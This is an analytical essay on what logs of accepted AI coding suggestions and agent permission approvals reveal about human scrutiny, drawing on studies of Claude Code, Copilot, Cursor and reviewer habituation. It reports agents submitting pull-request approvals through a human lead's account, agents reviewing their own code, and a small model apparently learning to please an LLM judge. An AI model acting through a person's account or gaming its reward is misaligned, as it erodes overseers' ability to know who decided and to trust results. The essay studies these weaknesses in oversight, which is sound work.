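Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may need permission to edit a file. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes the records a company can export of decisions to allow or refuse these edits. Each record contains the decision, "accept" or "reject", and its source.

Suppose an agent makes 40 edits in an ordinary interactive session, and at the first prompt the programmer allows edits for the rest of the session. The log will contain 40 acceptances. One will have the source "user_temporary", meaning that the programmer answered a prompt, and the other 39 will have "config", meaning that Claude Code decided automatically. Anyone who counts only the acceptances will find 40 approvals, although the programmer made one choice, before the agent had written most of the code.

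Keeping the source field helps only partly. "Config" covers company policy, the programmer's own rules and tools that are always safe, and the entry doesn't show which applied. In non-interactive sessions, and in programs built with Anthropic's development kit, later edits keep the label of the original choice, so all 40 would appear to be the programmer's decisions.

Automatic approval is now common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. A separate model screens each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. It doesn't check whether the code is correct, so an edit that calculates a tax rate wrongly would normally go through. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that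 skips all permission prompts.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

People still review many of the pull requests that agents submit, but they may become less careful as they get used to the agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, a June 2026 preprint, Yu, Jia and colleagues looked for this in reviews of pull requests by agents such as Copilot, Devin and Codex on public GitHub projects. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

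| Measure | Early reviews | Late reviews | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

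Comparing the two halves of each person's reviews gives a safer estimate of how much individual reviewers changed. If the researchers formed the tenths from raw review counts, which their description leaves open, the last tenth would come mostly from the most active reviewers, who may have been more lenient from the start. The comparison of halves avoids this problem, and the rise it shows, six or seven percentage points, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

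Reviewers may have become more lenient with everyone. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, the rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. General leniency is therefore unlikely, but either better agents or less careful review of their work could explain the pattern. Human work may also have become harder to approve if developers were giving the easy tasks to agents.

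The pull requests didn't get smaller, although size is only a rough guide to difficulty. For each of 343 reviewers, the researchers also estimated whether approval rose with the number of reviews completed or with the calendar date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%, which suggests that steady improvement in the agents was not the main cause of the rise.

This last control is the most relevant to whether the agents improved, but it is weak. Reviewers gain experience over time, so experience and date are hard to separate. Experience can also improve the code, because a reviewer who assigns work to an agent learns which tasks suit it and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during 2025.

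The case for habituation rests largely on a 22% drop in comments. The argument is that reviewers who had simply learned to trust good agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely, whereas the drop suggests that they inspected less.

But reviewers write comments largely to point out problems. Someone who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave no comments, just like someone who never opened the file. Suppose that approving reviews contain no inline comments and all other reviews contain 1.4 on average. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would then lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole observed drop, without anyone reading less carefully. This is an extreme case, since some approvals include comments, but it makes the correlation between approving more and commenting less (-0.56) much less informative than it looks.

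The approval rate is ambiguous too, because it counts reviews rather than pull requests. If a reviewer comments on a pull request twice before approving it, one review in three is an approval, but if they comment only once, it is one in two. An agent that needs fewer corrections will therefore raise the approval rate even if reviewers keep the same standards.

The longer time before a review is consistent with a growing backlog, which could lead people to skim. But this measure combines waiting with reading, and most of the extra ten hours was presumably waiting. The study is good evidence that reviewers approved agents' work more readily as they gained experience, but much weaker evidence that they inspected it less. Eye tracking or pull requests with planted faults could help settle whether they did.

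### Reading permission prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it planted a permission prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

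This is stronger evidence of a lack of scrutiny than any approval rate, because the right answer was known. But the testers had no project to protect, so they had less reason to read than a programmer at work. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which people reached the later prompts, since those who click through quickly would reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with its automatic check, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad.

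Its figures from real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. If nearly all the requests are safe, though, someone who reads each one carefully will also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything, but someone can reject a sensible plan just because they prefer a different approach.

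Developers who review code carefully do not always take the same care with permissions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered a question about code review, 105 (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

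That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.383), but the sample is too small to establish that the two groups behave alike. The odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), so the careful reviewers' odds of approving without a close look could plausibly be anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher than the other group's.

"At least one of seven" is also a low threshold. A developer who studies every command but lets the agent search the web freely counts the same as one who approves everything. In the whole sample, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services, so developers seem to consider risk to some extent. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can also be reasonable.

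Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, were also less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Knowing about the risks was not associated with closer review. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, but this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

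The researchers recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They discarded 251 of the 583 submissions, all from the social media group, because the respondents had finished too quickly. This probably removed many bots and careless answers. But people who rush through surveys may also rush through permission prompts, so the remaining sample could be more careful than developers in general.

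The answers are self-reports, and the survey had no question about lists of pre-approved commands. Developers who have pre-approved all the harmless commands see only the doubtful ones, so approving requests without reading them is a worse habit for them than for developers who see every request.

### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Developers who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped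 by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That would be a sensible use of attention, because many steps are trivial and a mistaken approach may become obvious only after several of them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers reported watching their agent's output and intervening when needed.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it appears. A user who approves each action can object by answering "no" at a prompt. Automatic approval removes the prompts, so the user has to interrupt the agent to object. Interruptions could therefore increase even if the user is paying less attention overall.

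People also interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with checking its work. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users provided missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its report five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Its default settings also push newcomers towards manual approval.

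Some users have surely moved from approving to monitoring, and others have probably stopped looking, but the interruption rate isn't enough to determine the proportions. Even at a rate of 9%, users don't interrupt about 91 of every 100 turns, and they may have followed those turns closely or been working on something else. The log records an uninterrupted edit as an automatic acceptance whether or not the user watched it. Complacency is a particular risk for developers who run several agents at once.

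### What one approval can contain

An approval with a person's name on it may not show what that person did. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for that audience. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

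Developers often review code manually without fully understanding it. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those same agents had written, and 74% said a human always or usually verifies the problems an AI review tool flags. Checking those flags catches false alarms but not faults the tool missed. Skitka's students similarly overlooked events that their aid did not report.

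Manji's case shows how much unreviewed acceptance an approval record can hide. He is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes software for credit funds, and he and two engineers make up its engineering team. From 3 October 2026, the team required every change to its main branch (the shared version of the code) to pass its tests and be approved from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges that followed, excluding routine updates by a bot, met the rule.

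For 71 of the 263 (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. He didn't record which, and GitHub displays both as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had helped write it. Some of these merges may have involved no human judgement, but nobody can now determine how many.

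The engineers' own approvals sometimes involved agents. One engineer described using review agents that read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then read the agents' findings, checked them against real data or other evidence from outside the diff, and decided whether to approve. GitHub recorded the agents' reading, the engineer's spot check and the engineer's decision as a single approval. The check may have been good, but as Manji points out, a person who validates an agent's findings may share its blind spots.

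A detailed written review doesn't prove close reading either. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. Agents may have drafted the text, and it's impossible to tell from the record how closely the engineer checked it. Where agent-drafted reviews are common, counting comments, as Yu and colleagues did, could overstate how much people inspect.

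The evidence comes from one small company, as described by the person who set up its workflow, and only two engineers answered his questions. The 27% figure therefore can't be generalized to other teams. But the record would be just as ambiguous anywhere agents act through people's accounts.

An approval can also omit the reviewer's conditions. The engineer who used review agents approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged into the main branch without the fix.

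## How much scrutiny can be read from an acceptance log

One entry in an acceptance log doesn't show whether anyone checked the code. A small probability model shows why the overall acceptance rate, even across a company's millions of entries, can't reveal how often people check.

### One rate and several unknowns

Let the examination rate, *e*, be the share of shown suggestions that programmers check before accepting them or passing over them. The acceptance rate is then a weighted average:

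P(accept) = *e* × P(accept if examined) + (1 − *e*) × P(accept if not examined)

The acceptance rate for examined suggestions depends on how good the suggestions are and how well programmers tell right from wrong. If *q* is the share of suggestions that are right:

P(accept if examined) = *q* × P(accept if examined and right) + (1 − *q*) × P(accept if examined and wrong)

A deferred check counts as "not examined" here.

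Suppose that 60 of 100 suggestions are right, and that programmers who examine a suggestion accept it 90% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Suppose also that when they don't examine it, they accept it 70% of the time either way. These numbers are invented, and most measured acceptance rates are much lower. Programmers who examine every suggestion would accept 54 right ones and 4 wrong ones, while those who examine none would accept 42 right ones and 28 wrong ones.

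| Examination rate | Accepted | Share of accepted that are right | Passed over | Share of passed over that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 93% | 42 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 75% | 36 | 33% |
| 0 | 70 | 60% | 30 | 60% |

Developers accept more suggestions when they scrutinize them less. On a dashboard, the rise in the acceptance rate from 58% to 70% would look like an improvement, even though the share of accepted code that is wrong has gone from 7% to 40%.

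A company that observes a rate of 64% also can't work backwards to the examination rate, because several combinations produce the same figure:

| Suggestions that are right | Examination rate | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | 1 | 64% | 95% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 64% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 64% | 59% |

This table uses the 90%, 10% and 70% from the example, which the company wouldn't know either. Without them, the company can't rule out that nobody checks anything, since programmers who never read a suggestion could still press Tab 64% of the time. More data of the same kind would make the 64% more precise but wouldn't narrow down the explanation.

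Changes in the acceptance rate over time are just as ambiguous. If the rate rises from 58% to 64% after a new model comes out, the share of correct suggestions may have risen from 60% to 67.5%, or programmers may have stopped examining half of all suggestions.

The company could tell the two apart by inserting suggestions it knew to be wrong, as Hutchison's team did in Clover. Programmers in the example would accept 10% of these if they examined every suggestion, 40% if they examined half and 70% if they examined none.

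### Unread suggestions that count as refusals

The example assumes that programmers accept most of the suggestions they don't examine. With inline completion, the opposite may be more common, because the log records a rejection when someone keeps typing without looking at the grey text.

Suppose instead that programmers accept only 10% of the suggestions they don't examine, with the other numbers unchanged. At an examination rate of 0.5, they accept 34 suggestions, of which 30 (88%) are right. They pass over 66, of which 30 (45%) are also right. The accepted suggestions are still fairly trustworthy, but assuming that the ones passed over are bad code would be wrong nearly half the time.

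The acceptance rate now falls as scrutiny decreases, from 58% when programmers examine everything to 10% when they examine nothing. Less scrutiny therefore raises the rate if programmers accept unexamined suggestions more often than examined ones, and lowers it if they accept them less often. In both versions of the example, less scrutiny makes the accepted code worse, until it is no better than the suggestions as a whole.

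There is good evidence that people reject many suggestions without examining them. In the 2022 Copilot sessions, Mozannar and colleagues found that participants writing new code repeatedly rejected several suggestions in a row by continuing to type, without stopping to verify any of them. This helps explain why they accepted only 7% of the suggestions shown during that activity.

Some developers of coding assistants try to separate blind rejections from considered ones. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* treats rejections within 0.3 seconds as blind and calculates their share of all rejections and of all suggestions. For example, suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions and reject 70, 28 of them within 0.3 seconds. Blind rejections are then 40% of rejections and 28% of suggestions, and leaving them out raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 42%.

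This correction catches only the fastest refusals. It misses someone who types for two seconds while looking only at their own line, who has also refused the suggestion without reading it. It also doesn't address blind acceptances, so it would make the assistant look better without making the acceptances any more reliable.

Companies can also draw unsupported conclusions from refused suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), on the assistant in JetBrains' code editors, gives an acceptance rate of about 30% and infers that the company could probably avoid generating two-thirds of completions without drastically affecting users. That may be true, but it assumes that a suggestion nobody accepts is of little use. A programmer can take an idea from a suggestion and write their own version without accepting it.

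### Acceptance and feeling productive

The most influential argument for using the acceptance rate comes from GitHub's *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people using Copilot's technical preview for their everyday work and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a productivity score.

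Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive people felt, at 0.24. The total number of acceptances had a much weaker correlation (0.11), and the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had none. In such a large sample, the 0.24 correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in acceptance rate account for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt.

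Both measures may reflect the same trust in Copilot, so the correlation doesn't show that people who accepted more got more done. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident probably wouldn't be more productive for it.

The sample was also selective. About 12% of the people emailed were included in the analysis. All of them had agreed to receive messages from GitHub, and they accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot users in general.

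Changes in the acceptance rate can easily mislead. In the same logs, the rate among users in the United States was 23.5% at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% during working hours. The weekend rate was higher mainly because different people were programming, so it doesn't show that people check less in their free time. When Ziegler and colleagues took each person's usual schedule into account, the hour itself made very little difference. People who mostly programmed at weekends accepted more suggestions in general, and people accepted slightly fewer when they worked outside their usual times.

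A company can also raise the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 whole suggestions. With split suggestions, they would see 100 first halves and accept 30, then see the 30 matching second halves and accept those too. The log would contain 60 acceptances of 130 suggestions, so the rate would rise from 30% to 46% even though the programmers received the same code. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommend the rate for comparing small changes to a model, but not as the only measure of quality.

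### Acceptance and finishing sooner

A better test is whether people work faster with the models whose suggestions they accept more often. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, about 80% of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as they could. Some participants had no assistant, and each of the others used one model, through either inline completion or a chat panel. Assignment was random, except that the group with OpenAI's GPT-4o joined later.

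The models available for inline completion were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Code Llama, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. Models with more parameters are usually more capable, and the larger Code Llama does better on standard coding tests.

| Model | Inline suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating for inline completion (out of 10) | Average time per task, compared with no assistant |
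|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds more |
| Code Llama 34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds less |

People without an assistant needed about 400 seconds per task. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, but of the two Code Llama models, the one with the higher acceptance rate and helpfulness rating had the longer completion time. As in GitHub's survey, participants' ratings agreed with their acceptances, but neither reliably indicated how quickly they worked.

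The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between acceptance rates of 5% and 9% could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the 64-second saving (p = 0.12). The times also combine inline completion with chat, while the acceptance rates cover inline completion only. The clearest difference in speed is between the chat groups, where people finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger Code Llama than with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). The study gives good reason to doubt that acceptance tracks performance, but it doesn't establish that acceptance ranks models wrongly.

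The participants' comments suggest why they accepted so little from the larger Code Llama. Of those who used it for inline completion, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller version and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions had nothing to do with the preceding code or were in the wrong programming language. A programmer can dismiss a suggestion like that in a moment, so a model could make many useless suggestions and still save its users a lot of time with the few good ones. The acceptance rate counts every suggestion equally, regardless of how much time it saves.

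Participants also accepted a suggestion three to ten times as often if they had asked for it with a key press. They were probably more likely to read a suggestion they were waiting for, though they may also have asked mainly when they expected the assistant to do well.

The overall acceptance rate in this experiment was 11.3%, compared with 27% in GitHub's survey. The difference is little evidence of the models' relative quality, because the experiment's editor showed a suggestion whenever someone paused for more than two seconds, and cut it off at a random length. Copilot used several rules to decide when to show a suggestion, and showed one at only about 15% of the points where a completion might have been appropriate.

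More recent evidence from Clover is similar. Hutchison and colleagues found that students who pressed Tab on a larger share of suggestions passed slightly fewer of the task's 26 tests, but the correlation was only −0.10, which means very little with 55 students. Their results also correlated only weakly with the share of planted errors they accepted (−0.17). A weak correlation makes sense because a student can accept a wrong line, see a test fail and correct it. Accepting the error still shows a lapse in checking at that moment, even if the finished program works.

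### Predicting acceptance without reading the code

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* shows that it can be fairly easy to predict an acceptance without looking at the suggestion, which should be hard if programmers accept suggestions on their merits. The researchers analysed about 66,000 suggestions that an internal assistant at a large technology company made to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. They compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features and kept the features on which the difference was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

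| Features of | Different for accepted suggestions | No meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Higher past acceptance rate, longer gaps between suggestions, longer suggestions and longer waits on average | Amount of code written by hand, how often they edited accepted code |
| The project | Higher past acceptance rate, less code before the cursor, longer waits on average | Number of comments, average length of suggestions |
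| The moment | Older version of the editor | Length of the suggestion, its similarity to the preceding code, time taken to generate it, time of day |

The researchers then trained a small neural network on 12 of these features to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. When they tested it on equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it was right 92.2% of the time. (Their headline figure of 97.3% is less impressive. It comes from a test set in which, judging by their other results, developers had accepted only about a tenth of the suggestions, so a program that always predicted rejection would have been right about 90% of the time.)

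None of the 12 features describes the suggested code. Removing the editor version reduced accuracy the most, by 9.6 percentage points. Removing the developer's past acceptance rate had the next largest effect, a drop of 3.9 points.

A developer may have a high acceptance rate because the assistant is good at the kind of work they do, so a high rate doesn't mean that they ignored the code. The editor version also gives some information about quality, because newer editor versions tended to come with different versions of the underlying model, which the company kept confidential. The company says acceptance was lower in newer editor versions because the model had learned from older code and was becoming outdated, but the researchers could not test this directly.

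The 92.2% may also be too high. The paper describes the developer's past acceptance rate as covering a recent seven-day window in one place and "all logs for a developer" in another. If that history included the suggestion being predicted, or later ones, the network's input already contained some of the answer.

Even with these reservations, the result is a problem for anyone who treats each acceptance as a separate judgement of the code. In terms of the model above, developers seem to differ in how often they examine suggestions, how readily they accept the rest, or how well the assistant suits their work. A past acceptance rate combines all three. If two developers see the same 100 suggestions from the first example, and one examines all of them while the other examines none, they will make 128 acceptances between them, 32 of them wrong. The developer who examines none makes 28 of the wrong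 acceptances and also accepts more suggestions overall.

### Effects of speed and display order

The paper also reports that developers and projects with longer average waits had more acceptances, and suggests that people are willing to wait for better code. Its table gives reason to doubt this, because the time the assistant took to generate a particular suggestion made no meaningful difference to acceptance. Developers who usually wait longer may accept more because they and their work differ from the rest.

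Randomised experiments are better evidence, and they indicate that speed increases acceptance. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes three experiments that randomly assigned VS Code users to different versions of Copilot. One compared two methods of drafting text in advance for the model to confirm, which is meant to speed up output. With the older method, suggestions took 11.4% longer to appear, and users accepted fewer of them. In another, Copilot displayed the relevant part of a suggestion as it arrived instead of waiting for the whole response. This increased acceptances, although the average time before a suggestion appeared didn't change significantly.

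Neither change was meant to make the code more accurate. Programmers probably did think about some of the extra suggestions they accepted, since a suggestion that arrives sooner is more likely to appear before they have typed past that point. But logs from before and after either change would show different acceptance rates for much the same code.

Speed had a similar effect in *Copilot Arena*, a free VS Code extension that shows two completions from different models. Users press Tab for the upper one or Shift+Tab for the lower one, and the extension counts each choice as a vote. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users over three months. The longer a pair took to appear, the less likely users were to choose either completion. Slow pairs might also have been worse or longer, so this is weaker evidence than the Copilot experiments.

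Because some users might prefer whichever completion is on top, the researchers randomised the order. Suppose 30% of users press Tab without comparing the two, and the rest choose the better model's completion 80% of the time. If the better model is always on top, it wins 86% of the votes. If it is always underneath, it wins 56%. With a random order, it wins 71%, so the careless votes narrow its lead but don't favour either model. (These numbers are invented too.)

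Ordinary inline completion has no such protection. It offers one suggestion and one convenient key to accept it, so the log records every careless press of that key as an acceptance.

Randomising the order also can't ensure that people choose correct code. Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation (between −0.15 and 0.10) between users' ranking of ten models and the models' rankings on three standard coding tests. They attribute this to the more realistic tasks that users brought, which is plausible. Another possible reason is that users vote for code that looks suitable at a glance, while the tests measure whether it works. With only ten models, the correlations are too uncertain to provide much evidence for or against either explanation.

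### Time to accept as a sign of scrutiny

A log with timestamps also shows how long a programmer took to respond to a suggestion, which is another clue to scrutiny. Chi and colleagues report that users took a median of seven seconds to vote between two completions, and take this as a sign that they considered both instead of accepting one immediately. That seems reasonable for a typical vote, but it is much harder to tell from the response time whether a programmer checked a particular suggestion.

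A quick acceptance may mean that the programmer didn't read the code, or that they knew what they wanted and recognised it at once, as Barke's participants did in acceleration mode. Hutchison and colleagues add that experienced programmers may reject a poor suggestion quickly because they have learned what bad code looks like, while beginners spend longer trying to understand it. Ranking programmers by speed could therefore group experts with careless programmers.

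Long times are no easier to interpret. Clover's suggestions were single lines, which take a few seconds to read, but students waited an average of 12.2 seconds before doing anything. They presumably spent some of that time thinking about the problem or looking elsewhere on the screen. Participants in the 2022 Copilot sessions took an average of 6.1 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so a few very long waits must have pulled the average up. If a programmer responds to nine suggestions after two seconds each and leaves the desk for two minutes while the tenth is on screen, the average is 13.8 seconds. The median, two seconds, describes how that person works much better.

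In the Clover results, these times were a weak indicator of scrutiny. Students who waited longer accepted slightly fewer planted errors, but the correlation fell just short of statistical significance. They also passed slightly fewer tests (correlation −0.17), although the paper's discussion describes the relationship as slightly positive. Students who waited less ran their code more often (−0.47), so some of them may have been checking it that way, yet they would look careless if judged by time on screen.

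Time to accept is most useful as an upper limit on how long a programmer spent checking a suggestion before accepting it. A programmer who accepts 40 lines after half a second can't have read them first. A log that also records the length of each suggestion could flag such cases fairly reliably. But programmers can also check code after accepting it, and the 2022 participants who deferred their checks did most of their checking then.

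## What a model learns from unexamined acceptances

A company can use its acceptance log for training in two ways. It can train a small separate program to decide which suggestions to show, without changing the model that writes the code. Unexamined acceptances then influence which code programmers see. Or it can train the model itself to write suggestions that people accept, and unexamined acceptances then influence which code the model writes.

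### Hiding suggestions that people would reject

A suggestion that the programmer is going to reject takes time to read and usually gives little in return, so an assistant can save time by hiding it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a rule for this. Under their assumptions, the assistant should hide a suggestion if the chance that the programmer accepts it is below

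*P\** = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting − time to edit it after accepting)

Suppose a suggestion takes one second to appear and four seconds to check, and the programmer would need 30 seconds to write the code but five to edit the suggestion. The threshold is then (1 + 4) / (30 − 5), or 20%.

If programmers stop checking, the four seconds disappear and the threshold falls to 1 / 25, or 4%, so the rule would show many more suggestions. Showing more would make sense only if the editing time included the hours people later spend on faults that a check would have caught. In principle it could, but those hours are very hard to trace to one key press. Mozannar and colleagues' best attempt to predict even the checking time from the log explained only 13% of the variation, so their filter relies on the probability of acceptance.

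Mozannar and colleagues trained a filter to decide whether to show a programmer a Copilot suggestion. The training data was two weeks of logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. The filter sometimes makes its decision from the existing code and the programmer's recent actions, before the model generates a suggestion, and sometimes after. The researchers tested it on past logs rather than on live users. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

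Out of 1,000 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 529, including about 46 of the 225 that programmers accepted, or about a fifth. The other 471 include 179 accepted suggestions, so the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%. The paper gives 45.6%, but its formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions when it should subtract 4.6% of all suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues expected their figure to be too high.

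In these results, every logged rejection counts as a suggestion worth hiding. If programmers reject good code without reading it, the filter learns to hide good code, and a hidden suggestion never produces a log entry that could correct the mistake. The filter also learns to let through the kinds of wrong code that programmers accept without reading.

The filter also has no direct information about what the programmer is doing. Mozannar and colleagues used the labelled recordings from the 2022 Copilot sessions to predict acceptances. Their accuracy was 61.9% from the log alone and 83.6% when they added the programmer's activity at that moment. A model trained on the log alone will attribute some of that activity's effect to the code.

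### A preference for fragments

Ranking suggestions by their chance of acceptance is also a problem when programmers read carefully, because it favours offering only the first line of a solution, which is more likely to be right than the whole solution.

To test this, Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 Python problems and cut each one off at every possible point. For a solution such as `return np.mean(x)`, the candidates ranged from `return` to the full line. A program trained on the Copilot log scored how likely programmers were to accept each candidate. When the first few lines of code were already in place, the top-scoring candidate was no more than a fifth of the full solution for over 60 problems, and a single token for at least 40.

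There was no such preference when the file contained only a description of the problem. Copilot may also have shown mostly short suggestions, which would have biased the scores. Still, every fragment in the test was correct, though incomplete, so a careful reader would have had no reason to reject it. Some of the distortion in what a model learns from acceptances would therefore remain even if users checked suggestions more carefully.

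### Rewarding a model for acceptances

Cursor, which makes the code editor that many of METR's developers used, trains its Tab model on acceptances. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that Cursor first considered a filter. Copilot had one in 2022 that skipped suggestions scoring below 15%, apparently based on their chance of acceptance. Cursor instead wanted the model itself to avoid producing unwanted suggestions.

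It uses reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher average reward. The reward is a number that depends on what happened:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects it | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

A suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 if accepted and −0.25 if rejected. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

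The training algorithm is a policy gradient method. It raises the average reward, *J*, by following this equation:

∇*J*(θ) = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) × *R*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is what the model did, π is the probability that the model does this in that state, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *R* is the reward. In practice, the training works like this:

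1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model and records which suggestions they accept.
2. For each suggestion, the algorithm calculates how to change the model's numbers to make that suggestion more likely in the same situation.
3. It multiplies the change by the reward. An acceptance makes the suggestion more likely, and a rejection makes it less likely, with a third of the force.
4. It averages these changes over many suggestions and updates the model. Cursor then releases the new version and starts again.

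The equation holds only for suggestions from the version being trained, so Cursor needs fresh data after every update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The program never runs the code or compares it with a correct answer, so the programmer's key press is the only evidence of quality.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use the 25% threshold as an illustration. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Adjusting for size may prevent the preference for fragments.

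The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would accept 38.4% of them, which is again about 30. They would reject 49 instead of 70, which is a benefit if rejected suggestions are distracting. But a good filter could achieve the same thing, so the result doesn't show that the model writes better code.

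The company reported these figures itself, without giving a sample size or any measure of correctness. The training rewarded acceptances, so a higher acceptance rate mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

An open-source imitation of the method provides no better test. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a version for the coding tool Continue that reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who looks away for ten seconds is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had another language model score the completions. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a model from the same family about 20 times its size. The small model may have learned to produce what the judge scores highly without becoming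 better at programming than the larger one.

### When wrong code earns a reward

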